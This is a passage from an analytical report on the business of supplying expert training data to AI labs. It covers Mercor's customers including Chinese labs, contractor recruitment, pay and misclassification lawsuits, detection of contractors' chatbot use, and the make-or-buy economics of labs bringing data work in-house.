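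### New labs and companies with their own models

Reflection AI and other newer labs now buy from Mercor as well. Their orders can be small compared with those of the largest labs. A researcher at one newer lab told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. Labs behind the frontier also tend to buy more written demonstrations, since adding good examples to a training set is easier than running RL on a large scale. Their arrival helps explain why vendors still sell the older products.

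Companies that would never build a model from scratch can also become customers. They can download an open model, which anyone may use and modify, and train it further on their own kind of work. Mercor tried this with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 and published the result in September 2026. EconoTimes reports that specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for the training. The share of a separate set of 480 tasks that the model completed at the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a customer would pay about $400,000 to $3.9 million for that many training tasks, which a bank or a large software company could afford. However, the trained model still failed most of the test tasks at the first attempt, and Mercor ran the experiment to show what its data can do.

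Foody expects companies to publish a test for their field, then train an open model that costs less to run than a frontier one, and then train models for their own customers. He argues that professional work depends on knowing both how a task gets done and how a particular company wants it done. A frontier lab can buy the first kind of knowledge from experts, but the second exists only inside the company.

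### Chinese labs

The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend $500 million a year with American vendors. Two entrepreneurs in the industry gave Forbes this estimate, which they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes. It covers all data labelling, with no separate figure for environments.

Vendors' known sales account for only a small part of this total. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and its smaller rival AfterQuery has at least $50 million of recurring revenue from China, according to Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarised the Forbes report. Mercor's revenue was rising, so more than half of its $614 million for the half-year must have come in the second quarter. That puts its Chinese sales at $6 million to $12 million for the quarter, or roughly $25 million to $50 million a year. If the total is right,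 Surge, Turing and others must sell about $400 million a year to Chinese labs.

虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data trade, gives a lower figure of one to two billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million) for China's core budget for advanced training data. Both figures could be right if the lower one leaves out purchases abroad or simpler kinds of data. Otherwise the Forbes figure is too high.

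There is some evidence of what the labs bought. In November ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, named nine American vendors, with stronger evidence for some than for others. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. According to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

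Chinese labs buy abroad partly because China's own data industry is weak. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one, as Dagher recounts. Lambert also wrote, in notes quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), that Chinese labs are often better off building the data or environments themselves. 虎嗅网 describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan, and only the first 5% of the items were done carefully. Chinese labs now train with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop the worst suppliers.

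Investors are betting that Chinese vendors will improve. In September, UniPat was discussing a funding round of about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, less than a year after the company started, according to 虎嗅. Better Chinese vendors would compete with American ones for the same budgets.

American politics could cut vendors off from Chinese customers sooner. The New York Post reported in August that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing all had Chinese customers, and that some held US government contracts. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that companies wanting government work should not also help Chinese firms on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Dagher proposes a ban on direct sales to listed Chinese AI developers. The government already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but the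 rule doesn't cover most of what vendors sell, such as simulated offices, which contain no real person's data.

Mercor is nonetheless expanding in the region. Besides planning its Asian office, it has hired a manager for its customers there, according to Roko's Basilisk. In early December the heads of Mercor and its rival Micro1 argued publicly over Mercor's sales to China, and Scale's founder also criticised Mercor. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian summary of a Forbes report. If that figure and the earlier 2% are both right, the share has at least halved, but sales may have held steady because Mercor's total revenue grew quickly over the same months.

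### Mercor's plan to depend less on labs

Chinese labs give vendors more customers, but they are also model makers, so Mercor has to sell to companies in other industries to reduce its dependence on model makers. According to 茄子, Mercor has told investors that AI start-ups and large companies will together bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028. It forecasts that model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

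Model makers supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.1 billion a year at that pace. Other customers supplied about $55 million, or $110 million a year. If sales to model makers stayed flat, other customers' spending would have to grow tenfold to match them by 2028 and twentyfold to reach double their level by 2030. That means roughly tripling each year for two years, then growing by about 40% a year for the next two. If sales to model makers keep growing, other customers' spending will have to grow faster still.

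Mercor's fundraising material names three financial companies, Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi, as customers, but no published figures show how much they spend. Foody wrote in November that large technology companies, developers of open models, makers of AI applications and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Mercor's services, but did not say how much revenue they bring in. A company can appear on such a list after a single trial. The number of these customers that order again would be a better test of demand, since a bank may test several models on its own work, choose the best one and stop buying.

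The growth in "enterprise workflows" that Barber and Denain's interviewees described is not evidence of these sales, because a lab's spending on a simulated bank counts towards the 91%.

Other vendors have tried to diversify. Palazzolo wrote in an earlier article that labs had cut their spending from time to time, and that companies such as Scale, Turing and Invisible were looking to new countries and to consulting for large businesses. Appen turned increasingly to Chinese model builders, but its revenue still fell in 2024, after it lost Google as a customer. Scale has expanded furthest beyond the labs, but by building applications, which is a different business from supplying experts.

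Mercor could also meet its forecast because model makers buy less. If they halved their orders, revenue from other customers would need to grow only tenfold by 2030 for the model makers' share to fall to a third. Mercor's total revenue would then be about $1.7 billion a year, less than the run rate it reported in June 2026.

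## How contractors are recruited, paid and classified

Mercor needs enough qualified people who are willing to work when an order arrives, whether the customer is a lab, a bank or a Chinese company. Vendors recruit nearly all of these people as independent contractors, whom the law treats as self-employed. A vendor can therefore take on thousands of workers for one project and stop paying them the day it ends. Workers have sued Scale, Surge and Mercor, arguing that they are employees and that the companies owe them the pay or benefits that employees are entitled to.

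### From application to the end of a project

An accountant who wants to work through Mercor creates a profile and applies to open listings. An AI voice agent then interviews the accountant by video for 20 minutes, going through their CV and asking follow-up questions to test their knowledge. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times, according to Contrary Research. Some jobs start with a written exercise in which the applicant assesses a model's answers against a rubric. Mercor reuses the results for similar jobs, so a doctor who passes an assessment of diagnostic skill does not have to retake it for the next one.

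If Mercor picks the accountant for a project, it checks their identity and background. The accountant then signs one agreement on the terms of work and another in which they agree to confidentiality and give up the rights to whatever they write. They also fill in a tax form and set up a Stripe or Wise account for payments. Some projects need a separate login for the client's own tools, such as its Slack channels. The accountant can start logging hours only after completing these steps.

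Workers and vendors disagree about how closely vendors watch those hours. Steve McKinney, who worked for Scale, alleged that its software took periodic screenshots of workers' screens and that Scale cut their pay when a task ran past its time estimate. Scale disputed his claims. Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that workers who sued Mercor after a data breach have also complained that it monitored their computers, which Mercor disputes.

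Projects can end or change at short notice. According to AI Productivity, a site that summarises AI news, Mercor replaced a project called Musen, which had about 5,000 workers, with one that paid less per hour but let people work more hours. A worker whose rate fell by a fifth would have to work 25% more hours to earn the same.

New work can arrive just as abruptly. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge and New York magazine about contractors who rejoiced when managers announced new tasks at 7 p.m. One asked on Slack how long the tasks would last, and another asked "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, so they swapped tips on staying awake. Mercor correctly tells contractors that they can choose which projects to take, but people who don't know when the next task will come have good reason to accept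 whatever is available.

### What the work pays

Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* puts average US pay for freelance AI training at $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor's own average was much higher, at $85 in October 2025 and $86 in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) found listings from $10 an hour for bilingual work to $150 for finance. Mercor's average had reached $110 by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. That is 29% more than a year earlier, although Mercor may have hired more specialists rather than paid the same people more.

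| Work | Hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level rating and labelling | $12–25 | Early 2026 | Estimate from several job sites, Mercor |
| Mid-level work | $25–53 | Early 2026 | Estimate from several job sites, Mercor |
| Expert work | $75–200 or more | Early 2026 | Estimate from several job sites, Mercor |
| Biology or social science, with a PhD | $60–70 | Early 2026 | Listings, Mercor |
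| Corporate law | $85–120 | Not given | Copied listing, Katalysia |
| Software engineering | Up to $120 | October 2026 | Listings, EconoTimes |
| Condensed-matter physics | Up to $170 | October 2026 | Listings, EconoTimes |
| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | October 2026 | Listings, EconoTimes |

Biologists with PhDs earn less than the bottom of Mercor's expert pay range and roughly half of what a software engineer can earn. Pay depends less on having a doctorate than on what the person could earn elsewhere and how much a lab wants expertise in their subject.

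Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, because most contractors work few hours. Contrary Research reports that in October 2025 Mercor had more than 30,000 active contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. At an average of $85 an hour, that is about 18,000 hours a day, or roughly four hours a week per contractor. If lower-paid contractors did most of the work, and the average rate was $40 for example, each contractor would have averaged closer to nine hours a week. Some contractors evidently work long weeks when a project is busy, so others must have had almost no work.

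Far more people have signed up than get regular work. If Mercor's run rate was $3 billion in October 2026 and two thirds of that went to contractors, it was paying for about 350,000 hours a week at the new average of $110 an hour. That would give ten hours a week to 35,000 people, less than 1% of the five million experts Foody counts in Mercor's network.

EconoTimes also described a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor earned in a week. The other contractor had moved from transcription and photo labelling to harder assignments, but was still searching several platforms for open projects. If the radiologist earned $200 an hour and the other contractor $25, the other contractor had only about eight hours of paid work that week.

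### Competing for the same experts

Pay is the most direct way to attract scarce specialists. Surge offered around $30 an hour early on, when Scale paid less, according to *Feeding the machine*. That rate now looks ordinary for general work, and vendors advertise their rarest recruits. Surge mentions winners of the Fields Medal, the leading prize in mathematics, while Mercor highlights former Goldman Sachs analysts and McKinsey consultants.

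Prompt payment helps too, especially as Scale's engineers once complained of missing pay. Mercor pays weekly, which is expensive for a company whose customers take longer to pay. Innodata's customers owe it about two months of revenue. If Mercor's customers were as slow, it would typically have been owed about $136 million for contractors' pay in the first half of 2026.

Handshake saves on recruitment because its job site, which more than a thousand university careers offices pay for, already has some 20 million students and alumni. Other vendors used to recruit there. In December 2024 a recruiter from Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors, wrote to Carla McCanna through the Handshake portal of Northwestern University, where she had just earned a master's degree in journalism. McCanna had never done data work, Nieman Lab reported, but the recruiter wanted a writer who could check facts.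 A few weeks later Handshake began competing with Outlier. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, says that rivals spend thousands on recruiters who pursue physicists on TikTok, and that those physicists already use Handshake.

Vendors also try to keep the contractors they recruit. They pay bonuses for referring colleagues, invite good contractors back without a new interview and promote some to reviewer. But Mercor acknowledges that many freelancers still work on several platforms at once, and its guide even describes the work available at Outlier, Handshake, Surge and AfterQuery.

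Vendors' totals overlap because people can join more than one vendor. Contrary Research credits Surge with about a million annotators and Turing with more than three million developers, but a programmer who has joined both is counted in each total. A lab that buys from two vendors may be paying both to vet the same accountant, and if it drops one, some of the same people can keep working for it through the other. A large pool therefore protects a vendor from competition less than it seems to. A vendor's record of how well each person did on its earlier projects is harder for rivals to copy, because only that vendor has it.

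Contractors who sign up with several vendors are less likely to be without work when one project closes, but they have to go through each vendor's interviews and background checks and avoid mixing up different clients' instructions.

### Dismissed for using AI

A contractor can finish faster by asking a chatbot to do the work, but the lab then gets a model's judgment after paying for a person's. Vendors forbid this, and Cox (2026) reported in September, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that people on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs over it. Cox spoke to three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, and obtained internal documents, one of which gave a figure of more than ten thousand contractors on OpenAI projects. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, though nobody has published a count.

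Other contractors review the work to catch them. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks completed very quickly. The instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern and not rely on a single clue. They may not use GPTZero or other programs that claim to detect AI text, because these are unreliable. They also may not use AI in their own reviews, even for grammar or translation. When unsure, they post an example on Slack and ask colleagues, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but reviewers only post work that already looks suspicious.

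Reviewers must not tell suspects what gave them away, because that would help people hide their AI use next time. The rule also makes false accusations hard to answer. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly accuse 2% of the rest. They would accuse 400 people correctly and 190 by mistake, so about a third of the accused would be innocent. Nobody has published the real error rates. Mercor told Cox that it removes experts immediately once it confirms they used AI, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It did not describe the tools.

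One contractor showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor admitted using AI and said they had "just needed a little boost". Pay by the task makes it more tempting to use AI. An accountant who spends ten hours on a $700 tax problem earns $70 an hour, but with a chatbot's help the problem might take two hours, which works out to $350 an hour. Hourly pay removes most of that gain, but the vendor then has to verify the hours people claim.

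The vendor pays for checking work for AI use out of its own margin. If this doubled the six minutes of review on an hour of the accountant's work, billed at $150, the vendor would keep $30 instead of $40, and its margin would fall from 27% to 20%. Failing to catch AI use costs the vendor more. When a lab rejects ten hours of work that the vendor has already paid for, the vendor loses $1,000, as much as it keeps from 25 hours of good work.

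Careless work is also hard to spot when the task is to choose between two answers. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. A vendor can catch this by having two people judge some of the same pairs. If careful raters agree on 80% of pairs, they will differ on about four out of 20, while someone choosing at random will differ from a careful rater on about ten. The vendor pays for those 20 judgments twice, and must compare both raters with other people to learn which one is at fault.

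### The legal test

American employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, and their employer pays part of their payroll taxes. Independent contractors get none of this. Under federal wage law, courts decide which category a worker belongs to by asking whether they depend economically on the company or run their own business. An agreement that calls someone a contractor does not settle the question. The US Labor Department released a new rule on contractor status on 19 November 2026, according to *DOL Releases Final Rule Regarding Independent Contractor Status* (2026) by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. California has a stricter standard for its own wage laws, which the federal rule does not replace.

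California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test. The explanation in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by a firm that represents employees, gives them as follows:

- A: The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: The work is outside the company's usual business.
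- C: The worker has an established business or trade of their own in the same kind of work.

If a vendor fails any one of these tests, the worker is its employee. An accountant who works through Mercor can turn down projects, which supports Mercor on control. But if Mercor sets the format of every rubric, tracks the hours and has someone review each answer, that counts against it. A company such as Scale would have difficulty passing B because it sells data. Mercor could argue that it runs a marketplace that introduces experts to labs, but that argument is easier to make for a placement at a client than for a project Mercor manages itself. C depends on the person. An accountant with a practice and clients might satisfy it, while a laid-off journalist who works only through vendors probably would not.

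California exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers and accountants, from the ABC test when they are practising their profession. Courts then use an older test that weighs many factors, chiefly how much control the company has over the work. It isn't clear that correcting a chatbot's tax advice counts as practising accountancy. The law firm Reed Smith has warned telehealth companies that engaging physicians as contractors can bring misclassification claims, particularly in California.

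Screenshots, time limits and strict review rules help vendors catch poor work, but they also help a worker prove that the vendor controls them, which can support a claim to be an employee. A vendor's accounts could also help the worker's case, because a vendor has to claim control of the service to report gross revenue. Controlling a service is not the same as controlling a worker, but a worker's lawyer would probably point out the similarity.

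### The lawsuits

In December 2024, McKinney sued Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives in San Francisco. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale had promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payment. McKinney also alleged that Scale moved people to worse-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

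King & Siegel report that the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. Workers can usually object before a court decides on final approval, and no final approval has come to light. Scale denies liability, and the settlement means the court will not decide whether these workers were employees. The settlement equals about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. If 10,000 people shared it equally, each would receive $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

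Scale has faced other claims. In January 2025 six contractors said they had suffered severe psychological harm from disturbing material on Outlier, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* (2025). On 9 May that year Chloe Agape, a former worker in New York, sued Scale and HireArt for unpaid wages. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, reported that Agape had been a contractor, then an hourly employee, then a salaried one, and claimed to have done similar work throughout. If that is true, it is hard to explain why the work ever needed a contractor. Also on 9 May, the federal Labor Department dropped an investigation of Scale that had begun under President Biden.

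On 20 May 2025, a worker filed a proposed class action against Surge in San Francisco, alleging that it deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, lists unpaid overtime, training time and expenses among the claims in *AI Taskers and Trainers*. No ruling or settlement on these allegations has been reported.

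A loss would raise Surge's costs beyond hourly pay. Sacra's *Surge AI labor misclassification risk* mentions overtime, paid breaks, training time and expenses. If Surge paid $30 for an hour of work and billed $45, it would owe a little over $2 in payroll tax as an employer. Paying for one hour of training or waiting for every ten it billed would add about $3 per billed hour. Surge would then keep about $9.50 of the $45 instead of $15, and its margin would fall from 33% to 21%.

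In the most recent case, a worker named White sued Mercor in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, alleging that it had classified more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). There has been no public report of a decision on that request.

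Arbitration would move the case from court to a private arbitrator, so no judge would rule on how Mercor classifies its workers. It would probably also stop White from suing on behalf of the other workers. Workers can respond by filing many individual claims. ClaimsHero, which recruits claimants, is doing this over Mercor's data breach because Mercor's worker agreement requires arbitration. Companies usually pay most of the arbitration fees, so thousands of small claims can become expensive for them even if few succeed.

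### Who bears which cost

A lab can also contract with experts directly or employ them, as xAI does with some of its tutors. The choice determines who pays when there is no work, who pays taxes and whom the workers can sue.

| Cost | Vendor's contractor | Lab's contractor | Lab's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between projects | Worker | Worker | Lab |
| Payroll tax | Worker | Worker | Lab and worker, half each |
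| Health insurance, holidays and sick leave | Worker | Worker | Mostly the lab, depending on the contract |
| Recruitment and checking | Vendor, out of its margin | Lab | Lab |
| Claims of misclassification | Vendor first, though workers may argue that the lab is also their employer | Lab | Rarely arise |

On $100 of earnings, a contractor owes about $14 in self-employment tax, while an employee pays $7.65 in payroll tax and the employer pays another $7.65. Unpaid time can cost a contractor far more. Someone on $25 an hour who spends one unpaid hour waiting or training for every two paid hours averages $16.67 an hour. California's minimum wage is $16.90 in 2026, so an employee on those terms would have a minimum-wage claim, but a correctly classified contractor would not.

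These terms suit people who already have a good job. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that some contractors keep their regular jobs and train AI in their spare time. A salaried lawyer with health insurance loses little when a project closes. If the lawyer's salary is above the ceiling for Social Security contributions, the self-employment tax on an extra $100 of earnings is only about $3. The radiologist who earned as much in an hour as someone else did in a week was also doing the work alongside a medical career.

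It is different for people who have lost their main income. Futurism described Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months and joked to friends about training AI to take her job. Another Mercor contractor, the motoring journalist Peter Valdes-Dapena, had lost his job in 2024. The contractor who lost work for using AI told Cox they felt "no joy" in it. A worker in the Verge report was less worried about AI itself than about professional work becoming as insecure as driving a taxi or delivering food.

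Employee status would solve some of these problems but might take away the flexibility that other workers like. A vendor that had to pay for waiting time and overtime would have a reason to set workers' hours, and Sacra expects tighter control of schedules if Surge loses. Such a vendor would also have less reason to keep an accountant who works four hours a week.

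## The argument that labs will bring the work in-house

Some analysts, journalists and buyers of training data expect the largest labs to take over much of the work, even though a lab that employed its own accountants would have to pay them through idle weeks, when vendors' contractors go unpaid. They point first to how much labs spend. *Feeding the machine* reports that investors and industry insiders put labs' spending on training data in 2025 at more than $10 billion. If the five or so biggest buyers had split $10 billion equally, each would have spent about $2 billion. Mercor keeps about a third of what its customers pay. At that rate, a lab spending $2 billion a year would pay its vendors about $670 million on top of what the experts earn.

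Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, expected OpenAI to avoid many of these margins by building its own human-data team, which would get it more data for the same money. Kohli (2026), in *Who Leads the Human Data Market?*, agreed that vendors' margins at OpenAI's scale are large enough to justify an in-house team. The article appeared on the website of Careerflow, which sells managed data work, and much of it repeats Kourabi and Patel's findings, so it is more a vendor's concession than new evidence.

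Very large buyers also have options that smaller ones lack. Sacra's *AI labs internalizing human data* notes that these buyers can run their own raters, take a stake in a vendor or buy one outright. An outside supplier might then keep only overflow work, requests for unusual groups of people and independent checks.

### Who decides what to collect

In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Nathan Lambert describes buying preference data from a vendor while he worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Buyer and vendor first agree on a long document of instructions that covers priorities and awkward cases. Hugging Face's data then arrived in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first batches to adjust the instructions and hoped to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth. The team was not ready to make good use of the data in time, and had to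 keep collecting judgments about answers from models it had little confidence in.

Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, so a customer cannot always pause an order while it works out what went wrong. A lab with its own raters could move them to another task for two weeks. In a 2024 essay, Lambert considered it unproven that making the data can be separated from training the model.

The lab also knows most about what its model gets wrong, because it has every version of the model, the results of each training run and its users' complaints. A vendor sees only released models and whatever the lab shares. Sacra's *Owning the AI labeling feedback loop* describes a cycle of finding the model's weak points, deciding what data to collect and choosing how to score it. Sacra expects lasting profits to go to whoever runs that cycle, and the lab starts with the advantage. A marketplace that only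 supplies experts is easy to swap for another. Vendors are trying to catch up, for example by selling evaluations, and Handshake bought Cleanlab, which makes software for finding errors in data.

Anthropic has advertised for a manager to run its data collection for coding, computer use and alignment research. According to a copy of the advert on FindRoles, this person would "own 'data as the product'" and turn researchers' needs into ways of collecting data. Anthropic evidently does not want to leave the design of this work to its suppliers.

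Some labs also have data that vendors would have to buy. Huxiu (虎嗅) reported that records of how people use an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or roughly $150 to $440. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to build a copy of a spreadsheet program. Kourabi and Patel point out that its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people work in these applications. They expect Google to train on this behaviour eventually, but expect internal politics to slow it down.

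### What a lab could build for itself

In coding, a lab can make training tasks in large numbers without a vendor. SWE-rebench, a public set of programming tasks that Kourabi and Patel describe, began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Software discarded the unsuitable ones, worked out how to install each program and ran the tests before and after the change. It kept a task only if the change made a failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked before. This left 21,336 tasks, about one in twenty. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. But this method depends on tests that programmers had already written, and nobody has published a comparable set of tax returns with automatic checks.

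Labs can also do one part of the job themselves and buy the rest. seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes labs that already have their own environments and ask vendors only for data that fits the lab's specification. According to tomwong001's *The data industry is still immature*, Chinese labs distrust local suppliers' work, and ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams that help researchers build environments. Distrust of suppliers is less of a reason for American labs to do the work in-house, because they have better suppliers.

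### Whether vendors have a lasting advantage

Labs would have to keep paying vendors for something that nobody else could reproduce. Palazzolo doubts that vendors have anything like that, and wrote in The Information that their best days may soon be over. At some labs, Palazzolo reported, individual teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts with start-ups, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. OpenAI has a central data team that manages these relationships. Where teams and researchers sign their own contracts, a start-up can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue, but a researcher who tried it on a small contract can give the next one to another vendor.

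New competitors can enter the market easily. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Handshake passed a run rate of $150 million in November 2025, less than a year after it began selling data. Customers can also leave easily. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* reports that after Meta took its stake in Scale, Google, described as Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties and OpenAI wound down its work. Lambert found most vendors hard to tell apart and added that they cannot lock in their contractors, so if experts become scarcer, much of the extra money will go to the experts.

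This is good evidence that vendors have little advantage over one another, but weaker evidence that a lab could replace them. Handshake grew so fast because it could recruit from its own job site, which no lab has. When OpenAI hired former bankers directly to write financial models, Edwin Chen of Surge told The Deep View that turning experts' work into good data at scale takes technology that is hard to build (*OpenAI ditches data labelers for Goldman bankers*). Chen was defending Surge's business, but Lambert's trouble at Hugging Face suggests that a buyer can struggle even when a vendor organises the work.

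### The economics of making or buying

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when someone needs a service for a long time but cannot yet say exactly what it should be. A lab that wants tax data for the coming year is in that position, since it doesn't know which mistakes its next model will make. Coase adds that bringing work in-house makes sense only if the employer can organise it more cheaply than the market does.

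According to AcaWiki's *The nature of the firm*, Oliver Williamson later built transaction cost economics, the study of these costs, on Coase's paper, and both men won the Nobel prize. Williamson focused on what happens after the parties sign a contract. Many suppliers may compete for it, but once one has won it and adapted its equipment to the customer, neither side can easily replace the other.

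Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give an example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the printer breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim hard times and offer only slightly more than $3,500. The printer will do better to accept than to switch, and so loses nearly $2,000 a day to the publisher. Without the second publisher, the printer could only move the press elsewhere, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs, so the printer would accept anything above $2,500.

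The printer can also exploit the publisher by inventing breakdowns or high repair bills when the publisher has no other press available. Klein later called this danger "hold-up" in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988). If one company owns both the press and the newspaper, neither side gains by exploiting the other.

A contract can also reduce the danger, either because courts enforce it or because a firm that cheats loses future business. Klein and colleagues assumed that as equipment becomes more specialised, the cost of relying on contracts rises faster than the cost of managing everything inside one firm. They used this to explain why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers usually do not. A newspaper has to come out on time and needs a press nearby, while a book can wait and be printed far away.

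### Applying the test to training data

Many suppliers can produce a standard dataset, such as a thousand ordinary bookkeeping questions with answers, and many customers can use it. A lab can also look at a sample before paying, so it has little reason to make the dataset itself unless software can do the job for almost nothing.

A custom environment is closer to the newspaper's press. Suppose a start-up agrees to build a copy of one tax program for $300,000, designed for one lab's training system, and spends $240,000 on it. Another lab would pay only $100,000, because it would have to adapt the product. If the first lab pays nothing until the end, it can refuse the agreed price and offer slightly more than $100,000, leaving the start-up with a loss of nearly $140,000. Paying half in advance removes most of the problem, because the lab then owes only $150,000 and can gain at most $50,000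 by reneging.

The lab's own risk comes later, when the start-up's engineers may be the only people who understand the code and may charge heavily to fix it. The lab can protect itself by insisting on getting the source code. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic also requires vendors in most fields to build within set technical frameworks, which should make it easier for someone else to take over. Labs that keep the environment and buy only the tasks go further, because they own the one specialised part.

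A vendor that writes a secret rubric does not depend on its first customer, because it could sell the rubric to other labs. Every lab would value a good set of criteria for judging tax advice, for example. The author adjusts the criteria to one lab's automated judge, but that is a small part of the value. Fear of hold-up is therefore a poor reason for a lab to write rubrics in-house. Better reasons are that the lab may not want rivals to see its rubrics, and that nobody can fully describe a good one in advance. Klein and colleagues expected firms to make things themselves when a contract cannot specify their quality.

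Labs have the clearest reason to use vendors for recruiting. A lab may need 50 tax accountants for six weeks and then 50 pharmacists, while a vendor can offer the accountants to its next customer. A lab that acquired a vendor's pool of workers would lose some of this benefit, because rival labs would hesitate to use it, as they did with Scale. But a lab would have good reason to employ the few people who work for it all year, since it has trained them in its guidelines and they have learned how its model tends to behave, which is of little use to anyone else.

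### If vendors are interchangeable

The argument's weakest step is the inference that labs will do without vendors because vendors are interchangeable. If ten vendors can supply equally good accountants, one that raises its price from $150 an hour to $170 will lose the order. Competition pushes the price towards the cost of paying, finding and checking the experts, and a lab would face those costs too if it did the work itself. A lab that can change suppliers also has little to fear from hold-up. The vendor is usually in the weaker position in this market. Innodata's customers can cancel most of their projects at will, and a vendor that cheated one of about five big buyers would put a large share of its income at risk. Still, Lambert had heard several times of vendors that delivered data only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action.

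Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys environments from many vendors so that some types become a commodity and get cheaper, though the company has not confirmed this. It works with more than a dozen vendors, is often a new vendor's first customer, and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. Investors help pay for Anthropic's data by funding start-ups that compete for its orders. Anthropic has to manage all these suppliers, and has built a platform to do so.

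Mercor's gross margin has risen since 2025, although competition in a crowded market would probably have lowered it by now if vendors were fully interchangeable. Perhaps Mercor does something its rivals cannot, which a lab would also have to learn to do. Or demand may have grown faster than the number of good vendors, and the margin could shrink as others catch up. Labs gain from replacing Mercor only if its margin stays high and they can do the same work for less. Even a small internal team could help a lab bargain, since a vendor is more likely to cut its price for a customer that could manage without it.

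The work that is easiest to bring in-house may not be the work that labs most want to control. Sacra's *Labs Internalize Data Operations* predicts that labs will take over the simplest tasks first, such as standard annotation with off-the-shelf software, and keep hiring outsiders for scarce expertise. Lambert also thought that the need for rare specialists would stop companies from doing everything themselves. A lab can keep control while using outside experts by designing the data itself and paying a vendor for the experts' hours. Anthropic's data operations manager is responsible for the whole process, from requirements to finished data, and Sacra notes that the job includes managing vendors.

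## The argument that labs will keep buying from vendors

Vendors' executives expect labs to keep buying because labs need experts in hundreds of fields, in numbers that change from month to month. Invisible Technologies makes this argument most forcefully, in an essay on its website. It accepts that a lab's engineers can build environments for coding and maths, which they understand, but argues that a lab "cannot staff its way to coverage" of healthcare, law, finance and dozens of other fields. It says that building the software for a simulated fund accountant's office is easier than knowing what a good set of fund accounts contains and where experienced controllers disagree, which a machine-learning engineer can't learn from documentation.

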